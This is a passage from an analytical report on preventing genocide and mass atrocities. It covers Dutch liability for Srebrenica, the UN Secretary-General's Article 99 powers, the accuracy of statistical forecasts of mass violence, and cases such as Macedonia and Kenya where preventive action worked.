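The Supreme Court thought the Serbs would almost certainly have found the men during an inspection and done everything they could to remove them, and that Dutchbat was unlikely to receive effective help from abroad. It lowered an appeal court's estimate of the men's chance of escape from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The state therefore owes the relatives of these men 10 per cent of their damages.

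The 10 per cent figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it applies only to these 350 men. It does not mean that the Netherlands was 10 per cent responsible for the massacre. It also does not mean that 35 of the men would have lived, since the Serbs would probably have found all of them or none.

The International Court of Justice took a stricter approach in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It ruled that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, but awarded no money because nobody had shown that Serbian action would have stopped the killing. The Dutch state would probably not have owed the families of the 350 men any compensation under that test.

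The Dutch government accepted the 2019 verdict, according to DW's *Netherlands partially responsible for Srebrenica massacre* (2019). Relatives called it a humiliation.

### Apologies

Annan expressed "the deepest regret and remorse" in his 1999 report. In a statement on the fifth anniversary of the town's fall (United Nations, 2000), he acknowledged that the victims had been led to believe the UN would keep them safe. In 2010 Serbia's parliament condemned the massacre and apologised for Serbia's failure to do everything possible to prevent it, but did not call it genocide.

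The Dutch government apologised much later. In June 2022 the prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised to Dutchbat's veterans for the inadequate support they had received. In July the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, offered the victims' relatives her government's deepest apologies at the memorial near Srebrenica.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly created the annual day of remembrance, condemned denial of the genocide and asked the Secretary-General for an outreach programme in time for the thirtieth anniversary, Global Issues reported. Relatives were still burying newly identified victims when that anniversary came in July 2025.

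## What can the Secretary-General do under Article 99 of the UN Charter?

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General "may bring to the attention of the Security Council any matter" that "in his opinion may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". He can do so without waiting for a government to ask. This formal power already existed at the time of the Rwandan genocide and the Srebrenica massacre, and the inquiries into both criticised what the Secretariat told the Council or failed to tell it.

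### What the article triggers

The secretary-general of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had no such power and could summon the League's council only when a member state asked. The commission that prepared the UN's first sessions wrote that the responsibility under Article 99 would call for "the highest qualities of political judgment, tact and integrity", according to *In Hindsight*, an article by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, believed the drafters saw Article 99, more than any other, as turning the Secretary-General from an administrative official into a political one.

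The wording of Article 99 gives the Secretary-General wide discretion. He "may" act, so he is free to stay silent. "Any matter" covers a civil war or a massacre as well as a dispute between states. He needs no government's agreement because the article relies on his own opinion.

When the Secretary-General uses Article 99, the Security Council's only legal obligation is to meet. In *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws (2026), who wrote a standard handbook on how the Council works, point to Rule 3 of its rules of procedure, under which the president "shall call a meeting" if the Secretary-General uses the article. Members start by adopting an agenda, which they could in principle vote down, and after hearing the Secretary-General they need not pass a resolution, make a statement or meet again.

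Any Security Council member can also have a meeting on request, and other UN members can ask for one under Article 35 of the Charter. Article 99 therefore matters most when no government wants to raise a subject, perhaps because the country concerned is an ally. Otherwise, its value lies mainly in the publicity and the Secretary-General's standing.

A Secretary-General invokes Article 99 explicitly when he cites it to the Council. He invokes it implicitly when he uses its language without citing it, or when he asks on his own initiative for an urgent meeting. An ordinary briefing, such as a periodic report on a peacekeeping mission, happens because the Council scheduled it. Since the 1990s, implicit invocations and ordinary briefings have become hard to tell apart because Secretaries-General talk to Council members all the time. When Kofi Annan asked to brief the Council on the Middle East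 in April 2002, his spokesperson said that he was acting under Article 99, but that "it's a phone call and not a formal letter any more".

### Four uses and what followed

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within days, and Belgium sent in troops. On 13 July Hammarskjöld wrote to the Council's president, using the wording of Article 99, and suggested a meeting that evening. At the meeting he cited the article by number and made clear that he was acting on his own initiative, not the Congolese government's. The Council authorised a UN military operation the next day. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for it, but they were soon backing rival Congolese politicians. By September the Soviet Union wanted to replace Hammarskjöld with a committee of three.

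In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. Kurt Waldheim wrote to the Council on 25 November that the crisis posed "a serious threat to international peace and security", and asked for an urgent meeting without citing Article 99. The Council met two days later and on 4 December unanimously called on Iran to free the hostages. Iran refused, and the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions in January 1980. The hostages came home a year later, after Algerian mediation.

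Javier Pérez de Cuéllar used almost the same words about Lebanon on 15 August 1989, when the fighting around Beirut had reached a new peak. The Council met that day and appealed for a ceasefire. A ceasefire followed in September, but Arab League mediators had arranged it, so it is hard to judge how much the Council contributed.

António Guterres explicitly invoked Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023, two months after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its military campaign. He warned of a humanitarian catastrophe and appealed for a ceasefire. Two days later the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution from the United Arab Emirates that demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire. Thirteen members voted in favour and Britain abstained. On 12 December the General Assembly made the same demand by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions, but its resolutions on such matters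 do not bind states. The Council first demanded a ceasefire in March 2024, when the United States abstained.

The letter may have helped win support for the draft, but it did not change the vote of the United States, which had already vetoed a weaker text in October. In 1960, by contrast, none of the five permanent members was willing to block a force for the Congo. In both cases, the Council's response depended much more on what its permanent members wanted than on how the Secretary-General had worded his request.

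In all four cases the crisis had already begun when the Secretary-General wrote. Article 99 could be used for early warning, but Secretaries-General have mostly used it to demand a response to crises that were already plain to see.

### Why the counts differ

According to Sievers and Daws, counts of how often Secretaries-General have used Article 99 range from four to more than a hundred. They say the total depends on whether the Secretary-General used the article's language or only said later that he had been acting under it, and on whether the subject was new to the Council. It also depends on whether he asked for a meeting or other action, whether a government asked at the same time, and whether he spoke or wrote, and if he wrote, whether the letter became public. Several cases could reasonably be counted or left out.

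| Case | Reason to count it | Reason not to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Trygve Lie told the General Assembly three months later that he had invoked the article | The United States had asked for the meeting, and Lie did not cite the article there |
| Tunisia, 1961 | Hammarskjöld cited the article | The Council was already meeting, at Tunisia's request |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | U Thant raised a subject that was not on the agenda, and later cited the article | He did not cite it in his original memorandum |
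| Cyprus, 1974 | Waldheim asked for a meeting in a public letter | Cyprus also asked, and the subject was already on the agenda |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Waldheim warned of a threat to peace on his own initiative | He did not cite the article, and his letter was private |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1987 | Pérez de Cuéllar called on the Council to consult about ending the war | He neither cited the article nor echoed its language |

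The Secretaries-General's own accounts of when they used Article 99 are unreliable. Pérez de Cuéllar described the Lebanon letter in 1989 as his first use of the article, but wrote in his memoir that he had used it on two other occasions. Annan wrote that he had "never found it necessary to use it", although his spokesperson had told reporters otherwise in 2002.

Later cases are also hard to classify. In September 2017, as hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled Myanmar, Guterres wrote to the Council calling for restraint. *How many times have Secretaries-General acted under Article 99 of the Charter?* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) describes this as action under the article, but Security Council Report says he did not invoke it. The Council held its first public briefing on Myanmar since 2009 and agreed on a statement in November, but remained divided over anything stronger.

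### Rwanda and Boutros-Ghali

Boutros Boutros-Ghali never invoked Article 99 on a strict count, but he used it often on a looser one. Sievers and Daws consider his initiatives on the former Yugoslavia too numerous to count easily. On 2 April 1993, for example, he wrote to the Security Council that the Bosnian Serbs were blocking aid to Srebrenica, and that members "may wish to consider what supportive action they might take". He did not ask for a meeting. The Council declared the town a safe area two weeks later.

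Boutros-Ghali's *An Agenda for Peace* called for more fact-finding so that the Secretary-General could meet his responsibilities under Article 99. But in practice he preferred to send the Council information and let its members draw conclusions.

Boutros-Ghali maintained that he had not seen the January cable at the time, but Booh-Booh and the Belgian government had sent him other warnings about Rwanda by March 1994. He treated the political deadlock as the main danger, however, and on that view he had little reason to sound an alarm about massacres.

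It is unclear whether Boutros-Ghali ever considered invoking Article 99 over Rwanda. He did not need it to get a hearing, because Rwanda was already on the Security Council's agenda. That only partly explains why he did not invoke it, since Secretaries-General have also used the article to press the Council to act on matters already before it. Hammarskjöld did so over Tunisia, when the Council was already meeting, and Guterres did much the same over Gaza.

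Invoking Article 99 in January or February 1994 could have given the whole Council information that only a few governments had. Secretariat officials were reluctant to share it because Rwanda sat on the Council, but secrecy was a weak reason to withhold it once UNAMIR had confronted Habyarimana and his party about the militia. Better-informed members might have asked harder questions before they renewed the mission on 5 April. They probably would not have strengthened the mission, since the United States and Britain had opposed that in February.

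By mid-April the Council was discussing Rwanda almost daily, so another request for a meeting would have achieved nothing. Boutros-Ghali's recommendations mattered more. The Carlsson inquiry thought that a Secretary-General can decisively influence the Council's decisions and mobilise political will among its members, but that in a real crisis a deputy can do this for him only to a limited extent. Boutros-Ghali was abroad for part of that month, and he did not recommend reinforcement.

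A firm recommendation from the Secretary-General might have changed the vote of 21 April to cut UNAMIR. A resolution needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so seven abstentions among the ten elected members would have defeated the cut even with all five permanent members in favour. The non-aligned members had recently wanted a stronger force, and a public appeal from the Secretary-General might have encouraged them to hold out. But seven abstentions would have been hard to get, and Rwanda's interim government held one of the ten elected seats.

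Even if the proposal to cut the peacekeeping force had failed, governments could still have withdrawn their own troops, as Belgium did. A larger force would have needed American consent. Boutros-Ghali could realistically have won at most a delay that kept more peacekeepers at the places where Rwandans were sheltering. The delay might have saved many lives, and it would have depended far more on his recommendation than on Article 99.

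The closest test of whether invoking Article 99 would have helped in Rwanda is Boutros-Ghali's letter of 29 April 1994. He asked the Security Council on his own initiative to reconsider its cut to the UN force, so the letter might loosely count as an implied invocation. The Council reversed the cut within three weeks, but governments were slow to send troops, and citing Article 99 is unlikely to have made them arrive sooner.

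### Frequent or rare use

Some former UN officials want Secretaries-General to use Article 99 much more often. In *The Secretary-General This Moment Demands*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) argues for a "standing practice" of invoking it when major powers break the rules and the Security Council cannot respond. He considers this a core responsibility of the office rather than a last resort. He also proposes regular public briefings to the Council and the General Assembly on emerging risks.

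Sri Lanka is a better example than Rwanda for those who favor invoking Article 99. In the final months of its civil war, in 2009, the army shelled areas crowded with civilians. The country was not on the Security Council's agenda, and Ban Ki-moon briefed members only once, informally. An internal UN review in 2012 concluded that Secretaries-General should use Article 99 more regularly and explicitly. Invoking it in 2009 would at least have forced a formal meeting, which no government had obtained.

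If Secretaries-General invoked Article 99 more often, they might also be able to invoke it earlier. A Secretary-General who keeps the article for the gravest emergencies will tend to wait until the emergency is beyond doubt, when it is too late to prevent. Routine use would let him raise an uncertain danger without implying that catastrophe was imminent.

The main argument for invoking Article 99 rarely is that governments resent the attention. *The New York Times* suggested that Waldheim avoided citing it over Lebanon in 1976 because Arab governments did not want the UN involved. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of that year, and Waldheim left the episode out of his annual report and his memoirs. A Secretary-General may also need to mediate with a government that he has just described as a threat to peace. If repeated appeals produce nothing, members could start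 to ignore them.

The Secretariat's attempts at routine early warning also met resistance. In November 2010 Britain, then president of the Council, introduced "horizon-scanning" briefings in which the head of political affairs could raise any country that worried the Secretariat. The Council held them almost monthly for 14 months. Some members objected, as did some of the countries under discussion, and the briefings ended after December 2013. The Council had recognised the potential of Article 99 in a 2001 resolution, and in 2014 it encouraged the Secretary-General to use the article. Its members seem more willing to support early warning in general than to hear warnings about particular countries.

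These briefings are weaker evidence against frequent invocations than they first appear, because they depended on the goodwill of whichever country held the presidency. The United States was president twice in those 14 months and held no briefing either time. Rule 3 gives the president no such choice when the Secretary-General invokes Article 99. Governments could retaliate politically against a persistent Secretary-General, but they could not end the practice just by declining to hold meetings.

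He can also work more quietly by appointing his own envoys. Guterres chose one for Sudan in November 2023, and the Council welcomed the appointment ten days later. In March 2026 he sent Jean Arnault as his envoy for the conflict in the Middle East. The Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) argues that Council paralysis leaves more room for this kind of diplomacy. An envoy can start work without a Council vote, but appointing one does not oblige the Council to discuss anything.

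The case for invoking Article 99 more often is strongest when a country is not on the Security Council's agenda and no government wants to raise it. An invocation then secures a meeting that would not otherwise happen, and if it fails, it does little harm to the people in danger. When the Council is already meeting and a permanent member opposes action, as over Gaza, an invocation is mainly a public appeal. A Secretary-General may still think the appeal worth making, but he should not expect it to change the vote.

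### The 2026 selection

Guterres does not appear to have invoked Article 99 explicitly since December 2023. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Council had not agreed on a successor by the start of that month. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, led the informal poll of 30 November but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight votes in favour, and only one permanent member opposed her, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

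When the General Assembly questioned six candidates in April and June, each faced a question about being more active as Secretary-General, including by using Article 99. Their public statements on prevention have been fairly general. In her opening remarks in April, Rebeca Grynspan promised to "act before conflicts erupt" and to accept the consequences of rejection, but did not mention Article 99, according to the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis*. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, suggested an early warning system to detect signs of conflict, according to Gulf News' *Who are the candidates vying to lead the UN?* Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, who has since withdrawn, spoke in July of sounding an alarm "that can help to produce a change".

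None of these remarks commits a candidate to invoking Article 99. A candidate can be vetoed by any of the five permanent members, and so has good reason not to promise action that could embarrass them. A Secretary-General who wants a second term faces the same pressure, because the permanent members can veto reappointment too. The United States denied Boutros-Ghali a second term in 1996. Ivonne Baki, another Ecuadorian candidate, has proposed a single five-year term so that the Secretary-General could make difficult decisions without worrying about reappointment.

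## How accurately can mass violence be forecast?

Officials often complain that they hear too many warnings and that most prove wrong. This is hard to test for cables, letters and human rights reports, because nobody seems to have counted how many were wrong. Statistical forecasts are easier to check. Researchers have built models of mass violence since the 1990s, and several have published how accurate their forecasts were.

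### Why most alarms are false

A model's sensitivity is the share of outbreaks of mass violence that it flags in advance. Its specificity is the share of countries without an outbreak that it leaves unflagged. Its precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be right, which is what an official who receives an alarm most needs to know.

A model's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, or how often the event happens. Suppose mass killing begins in two of 160 countries each year, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the countries where it begins and 80 per cent of those where it does not. On average, the model will flag 1.6 of the two outbreaks and wrongly flag about 32 of the other 158 countries. Only about one in twenty of its alarms will be right.

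To reduce false alarms, forecasters mainly have to get better at recognising countries where no outbreak will occur. If the model kept its sensitivity but raised its specificity from 80 to 95 per cent, it would give only eight false alarms, and about one alarm in six would be right. Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the model caught every outbreak, only two of about 34 alarms would be right at a specificity of 80 per cent.

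The model is still useful even though only one in twenty of the countries it flags will suffer an outbreak. Without it, an official knows only that one country in 80 will suffer one. Among the countries it does not flag, about one in 300 will. The model narrows the search to a fifth of the world's countries, where four fifths of the outbreaks will happen.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of genocide forecasts because genocides are so rare. *New Lessons Learned* (Hazlett, 2011) puts the chance of a genocide beginning in a given country in a given year between 1955 and 2008 at about 0.4 per cent. A model that always predicted "no genocide" would have been right about 99.6 per cent of the time while missing every genocide.

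People also tend to ignore base rates when they judge a particular case. Woocher (2008) points out in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* that this may be worst among country experts, who focus on what is distinctive about their country and whom governments often ask for warnings.

### Harff's model

The best-known model came out of the State Failure Task Force, which was set up at the request of senior American policymakers in 1994 and later became the Political Instability Task Force. In 1998 the CIA commissioned Barbara Harff, a political scientist and consultant to the task force, to study what leads to genocide. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (Harff 2003) included campaigns to destroy political groups as well as ethnic and religious ones.

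She began with 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide in this broad sense. She then looked for conditions that set those 35 apart, and settled on six:

- a history of political upheaval
- an earlier genocide
- autocratic government
- a ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority
- an elite whose ideology justified persecuting or eliminating some group
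- little foreign trade

The model's estimated probability of genocide was about 3 per cent for a country in crisis with none of these six factors and 90 per cent for one with all of them.

Harff counted a probability of 25 per cent or more as an alarm. The model flagged 26 of the 35 genocides and 25 of the 91 crises that did not lead to genocide. Its sensitivity and specificity were both a little below 80 per cent, yet about half its alarms were correct, ten times the proportion in the worked example. The difference comes from the base rate, which was 28 per cent in her sample because she had left out every country that was not in crisis.

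Woocher (2007) noted in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* that, of the 75 crises the model predicted would not lead to genocide, nine did. He also found that a yearly watch list limited to countries already in crisis would often come too late, because 18 of 39 genocides between 1955 and 2002 began less than a year after the crisis did.

### Would the model have flagged Rwanda?

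Harff lists the nine genocides that her model missed. They include Yugoslavia in 1992, her case for the war in Bosnia. Rwanda in 1994 is not listed, so the model must have given it a probability above the cut-off.

This is weaker evidence about Rwanda than it seems. Harff included the genocide in the data she used to build the model, so the model was partly fitted to the event it then classified correctly. She also does not rank Rwanda against other countries in crisis at the time. The model's accuracy hardly changed when she repeated the analysis with only the first genocide in each country, which leaves out Rwanda in 1994 because of the massacres of 1963 and 1964. The model therefore did not depend on the 1994 case, but this does not prove that it would have flagged Rwanda in advance.

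A forecaster in January 1994 would also have needed recent data. According to Woocher, Harff's February 2005 analysis used trade figures from 2002 and other figures from 2003.

Forecasting Srebrenica would have been a different problem, because the massacre happened three years into the killing in Bosnia, which Harff treats as a single genocide lasting from May 1992 to November 1995. A model that forecasts new outbreaks is not designed to predict a massacre within a genocide already under way.

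### Forecasting the next year

Hazlett found a flaw in how Harff chose her data. For crises that led to genocide, Harff used figures from the year before the killing, which an analyst could identify only afterwards. For each of the other crises, she used only one set of figures. The model therefore never had to distinguish the year before a genocide from earlier, quieter years in the same country.

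He corrected this by using only figures from the year before each crisis began. The corrected model did slightly better, predicting 82 per cent of the genocides, and 55 per cent of its alarms were right. But two of Harff's six factors, an earlier genocide and a minority elite, no longer helped to predict a new genocide. Analysts who had treated the six as a checklist were therefore giving weight to two factors that may not matter.

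Hazlett then built his own model, which added factors such as weak industry and whether the crisis had begun as a war. He tested both models on crises he had held back while fitting them, and repeated the test 500 times with different selections. On average, his model identified 76 per cent of genocides, and 62 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 73 and 54 per cent for the corrected version of Harff's. Because he had not used the test crises to fit the models, these results are the best evidence that such models can forecast mass violence and not only describe past cases.

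These scores concern whether a genocide will happen at any point in a crisis, and some crises have lasted more than 40 years. For officials who want to know about the next year, the results were much worse. Even when Hazlett lowered the cut-off for an alarm to 10 per cent, his next-year model caught only 56 per cent of genocides, and only 14 of its 67 alarms were right. He appears to have tested it on the same cases he used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

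Of the model's 53 false alarms, 17 came before genocides that did eventually begin, on average within three years. Eight of those 17 were for Iraq, which the model flagged every year from the start of its crisis in 1980 until the killing of Kurds in 1988.

Other false alarms were nearly right. Harff's model flagged Indonesia in 1997, and she thought that only international intervention in East Timor in 1999 had prevented a return to genocidal killing there. If a warning leads to prevention, researchers will later count the forecast as an error, so measured false alarm rates are probably somewhat too high, though no one can say by how much.

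The base rate has also fallen. Hazlett estimated that, with other conditions held constant, the chance of a genocide beginning in any year of a crisis fell from about 3 per cent in the mid-1970s to under 0.5 per cent in the 2000s. A model fitted to the earlier period will therefore tend to predict too many genocides in later years. For 18 crises that began after Harff's data ended, both models predicted about one genocide in total, and none occurred.

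### The systems in use now

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project ranks more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing, which it defines as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. Its 2025–26 assessment, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, uses about 30 measures, including infant mortality, recent coup attempts, battle deaths and government censorship. Burma, Chad and Sudan ranked highest.

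The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes the top 30 countries as high risk and the ranking as a starting point for further analysis. A high rank does not mean that a mass killing is likely. India ranked fourth, above every other country without a mass killing already under way, but the project estimated its risk of one by the end of 2026 at 7.5 per cent, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

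Mass killings are so rare that such a list cannot be very precise. If two begin each year, at most two of the top 30 countries will have one, so at best one alarm in 15 would be right. The ranking also has a short record. Until 2016 it covered only killing by states, and the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* advises against comparing those results directly with later ones. At two outbreaks a year, the rankings since then have had fewer than 20 outbreaks to predict, too few to distinguish a good model from a fairly good one.

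ViEWS, a forecasting system at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, predicts how many people will die in armed conflict. PRIO (2025) reports that it correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These scores look better than the others, but the task is easier because wars that kill many people in one year usually continue into the next. Polskie Radio's *Study warns thousands likely to die in global conflicts in 2026* (2025) reports a forecast, apparently from ViEWS, that names Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan as the deadliest conflicts, and all three were already deadly. Judging the system would require knowing how many of the ten a person could name by repeating the previous year's list.

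### Which country, when and where

A forecast of structural risk can identify a country where mass violence is more likely over a period of years. A timing forecast identifies the months when the risk is rising. Tactical warning identifies a town and a day, and usually comes from people on the ground, such as Dallaire's informant.

| System | What it forecasts | Published or implied score | What it offers |
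|---|---|---|---|
| Harff | Which crises lead to genocide | 26 of 35 caught, 26 of 51 alarms right | Structural risk |
| Hazlett's next-year model | Genocide beginning next year in a country in crisis | 56% caught, 14 of 67 alarms right | Structural risk and weak timing |
| Early Warning Project | New mass killing in any country | At most about 1 alarm in 15 right each year, if two begin | Structural risk |
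| ViEWS | Deaths in armed conflict | 6 or 7 of the ten deadliest countries | Likely scale of violence, with some timing |

The models are best at structural risk because the conditions they measure change slowly. The Early Warning Project has ranked Ethiopia among the ten most endangered countries five years in a row, according to the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025). That is a good reason to watch Ethiopia, but it doesn't show which year is the most dangerous. Woocher reports that the Task Force's model of political crises was only 3 percentage points more accurate with data from one year before a crisis than with data from two years before, so the model can give little information about when a crisis will start.

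Timing is harder to forecast because it depends on events such as assassinations, which differ from case to case and are partly random. Over one month in late 2025, ViEWS more than doubled its projected death toll for Sudan in 2026, but the fighting there was already getting rapidly worse.

None of these systems can identify which town is in danger, or reliably identify which group. Harff's watch list of January 2004 included Sudan, with southerners and the Nuba as the possible victims. It did not mention the people of Darfur, in the west, where fighting had begun almost a year earlier.

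Military intervention requires all three kinds of warning at different stages. Structural risk is enough to justify the cheap preparations that George and Holl recommended. Sending troops requires a forecast of when violence will begin, made several months ahead. UNAMIR deployed so slowly that a forecast of danger in Rwanda at some point in the 1990s would not have put enough soldiers in Kigali by April 1994. Once troops arrive, they need tactical warning to know which churches and stadiums to guard. At Srebrenica, Dutch troops were already in place and the war was three years old, so only tactical warning could still have helped.

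The complaint about too many warnings is therefore fair if the response is expensive. If violence would do 100 units of harm and a response works half the time, as in the earlier arithmetic on when to act, an alarm that is right one time in twenty justifies spending at most 2.5 units. That might pay for an envoy or closer monitoring, but hardly for a brigade. The complaint is weaker for cheap responses, since 33 alarms a year is fewer than three a month. A ranking can also reduce the amount of information staff have to follow. In 2007 the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide had two full-time professional staff, who could not follow 160 countries closely but might follow a dozen.

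### Do better forecasts lead to more action?

Woocher observed in 2008 that much of the work on early warning assumed a direct link between accurate forecasts and prompt action. He thought that accuracy had improved impressively, yet researchers still complained that decision-makers made little use of their work. This is some evidence against the assumption, although the forecasts may not yet have been good enough to make a difference.

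There is also reason to expect more accurate forecasts to have little effect. Leaders usually prefer to wait, and psychologists have found that people generally would rather risk a large loss than accept a small, certain one. Even if the share of alarms that proved correct rose from one in twenty to one in six, an official who ignored every alarm would still be right five times out of six.

Politicians value the forecasts. When the US Holocaust Memorial Museum presented one of its rankings, Senator Chris Coons said he believed that an early warning system and an active network of advocates might have prevented the killing in Rwanda or the Balkans. Governments did receive warnings about Rwanda, which is a reason to doubt this. The Global Fragility Act, which the US Congress passed in 2019, cites the museum's ranking as one of the indicators a president may use to choose priority countries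 for American help. But the act lists national security interests first and does not require a response to any particular rank.

A better test would be to compare the attention and aid that governments give to countries ranked just inside and just outside the Early Warning Project's top 30, the only countries it treats as high risk. The two groups face almost the same danger, so a consistent difference would suggest that the forecast itself had changed what governments did. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and until someone does, there is no good evidence that more accurate forecasts lead to more action.

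## When has a warning of conflict led to action?

Explaining why prevention failed in Rwanda and Srebrenica requires looking at cases where it succeeded, because features the two failures share may also be present in the successes. For example, the UN force in Rwanda was small, but so was the UN force in Macedonia, where no war followed.

### A force sent before a war

Macedonia left Yugoslavia in 1991 without a war, but it had a weak army, a large Albanian minority and a border with Serbia. Diplomats worried most about Kosovo, the neighbouring, mainly Albanian province of Serbia. A Serbian crackdown there could have sent refugees and fighters into Macedonia and drawn in Albania.

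President Kiro Gligorov of Macedonia asked the UN for observers in November 1992. Boutros-Ghali recommended a small force, and the Security Council approved it unanimously on 11 December. The force was to watch Macedonia's borders with Serbia and Albania and report anything that might threaten the country. Canadian soldiers arrived in January 1993, and Nordic troops soon replaced them. The first Americans came that summer. According to Jentleson, Americans made up about 325 of the original 1,000 troops and later more than 500 of 1,500. The force began as part of UNPROFOR and became a separate mission in 1995.

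These soldiers could not have stopped the Serbian army, and the Americans had low-risk duties. Gligorov valued them as "a signal to all those who want to destabilize this region". Jentleson also credits President George H. W. Bush's December 1992 warning to Milošević against using violence in Kosovo, and the observers that the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe sent to Macedonia.

No war broke out while the preventive force was in Macedonia, but it is uncertain how much credit the force deserves. The Yugoslav army had left Macedonia peacefully in early 1992, and Milošević was busy elsewhere, so he may never have meant to attack. In *Coercive Prevention*, Jentleson (2000) listed what a preventive deployment needs, including authority to use force beyond self-defence and enough troops to make that authority believable. The deployment in Macedonia, his main example of success,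 had a limited mandate, so either his list is too demanding or Macedonia was an easier case than he thought.

The mission ended for reasons unrelated to the danger. In January 1999 Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and on 25 February China vetoed the mission's renewal. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and Russia abstained. China argued that Macedonia was now stable, but most other governments saw the veto as retaliation. Less than four weeks after the mandate expired, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and more than 300,000 refugees eventually crossed into Macedonia.

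In 2001 Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian government for several months, until European and American mediators helped the two sides reach a settlement. The fighting began after the UN force had left, so the force may have been preventing such a conflict. But this is weak evidence, because the war in Kosovo had also left the region full of weapons and experienced fighters.

### What prevention cost

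Jentleson cites a study that compared the cost of prevention with the cost of war for outside powers. The last column below divides the cost of prevention by the cost of war to give the smallest reduction in the chance of war that would have made prevention worthwhile, counting only money.

| Country | Prevention | War | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonia | $0.3 billion | $15 billion | 2 percentage points |
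| Somalia | $1.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 21 points |
| Haiti | $2.3 billion | $5 billion | 46 points |
| Bosnia | $33.3 billion | $53.7 billion | 62 points |

The cost given for war in Macedonia is an estimate for a hypothetical conflict of intermediate intensity. The prevention costs given for the other three cases are also estimates, because nobody tried prevention on that scale.

Jentleson concluded that waiting almost certainly costs more than acting early. His figures strongly support this for Macedonia, where the force would pay for itself if it made war even slightly less likely. They support it much less for Bosnia, where a government unsure whether prevention would work could reasonably have refused on financial grounds, unless it also counted the Bosnians who would die.

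### Kenya

On 30 December 2007, Kenya's electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner of a disputed election. Supporters of his rival Raila Odinga rioted, police shot protesters, and gangs attacked people from ethnic groups they associated with the other side. More than 1,100 people died within two months, and hundreds of thousands fled their homes.

Ghana's president, John Kufuor, who chaired the African Union, flew to Nairobi in the second week of January. He could not get Kibaki and Odinga to agree, but they accepted a panel of African mediators led by Kofi Annan, who had left the UN a year earlier. Annan arrived on 22 January and insisted on a single mediation, so that neither side could look for a more sympathetic mediator. The United States warned several politicians and businessmen that they might lose their visas. On 28 February Kibaki and Odinga agreed to share power,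 with Odinga as prime minister, and the large-scale violence stopped.

Kenya, often cited as a success for prevention, is a better example of a quick response. A Kenyan commission of inquiry found that the intelligence service had predicted before the 2007 election that there would be violence, and that the security forces had prepared badly. Outsiders acted after the killing was already being shown on television.

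Mediators in Kenya also had advantages that were missing in Rwanda. Both rival leaders wanted to govern Kenya, whose economy depended on trade, tourism and foreign goodwill, so both stood to lose from a long conflict. Mediation needed no troops, and no permanent member of the Security Council objected. Kenya's neighbours had reason to help because much of their trade went through the port of Mombasa.

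### Ten cases compared

*Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* (Jentleson, 1999) collects studies of ten conflicts and disputes from the end of the Cold War onwards. The contributors followed Alexander George's method of asking the same questions about every case.

*Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* describes missed opportunities in Croatia and Bosnia, Somalia, Nagorno-Karabakh and Chechnya. In the same book, Astri Suhrke and Bruce Jones ask whether outsiders failed to act in Rwanda or acted badly, since governments had put a good deal of effort into the Arusha talks. The successes it describes are Macedonia; the Baltic states, from which Russia withdrew its troops; Ukraine and other former Soviet republics, which gave up their nuclear weapons; and North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear programme.

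Powerful governments had strong interests of their own at stake in most of the successful cases. Two concerned nuclear weapons, and the Baltic dispute concerned Russian troops on the edge of Europe. Macedonia borders Greece, a NATO member. Powerful governments had no comparable interests in Rwanda or Somalia.

Congo-Brazzaville is the exception. More than 1,000 people died there in 1993 after disputed elections, and the Organisation of African Unity sent Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, to mediate. He recruited the president of Gabon, who had family ties to both rivals, and the rivals reached a compromise. As in Kenya, the response was cheap and both sides were willing to bargain.

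Jentleson counted Congo as a success in 1996, but civil war broke out there the next year, and the chapter on Congo in the 1999 book is called "Prevention gained and prevention lost". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 1996 Jentleson also gave Bush's warning to Milošević some of the credit for peace in Macedonia. After the Kosovo war, however, he wrote that the Clinton administration had repeated the warning without backing it up, partly because it needed Milošević's help to carry out the Bosnian peace agreement.

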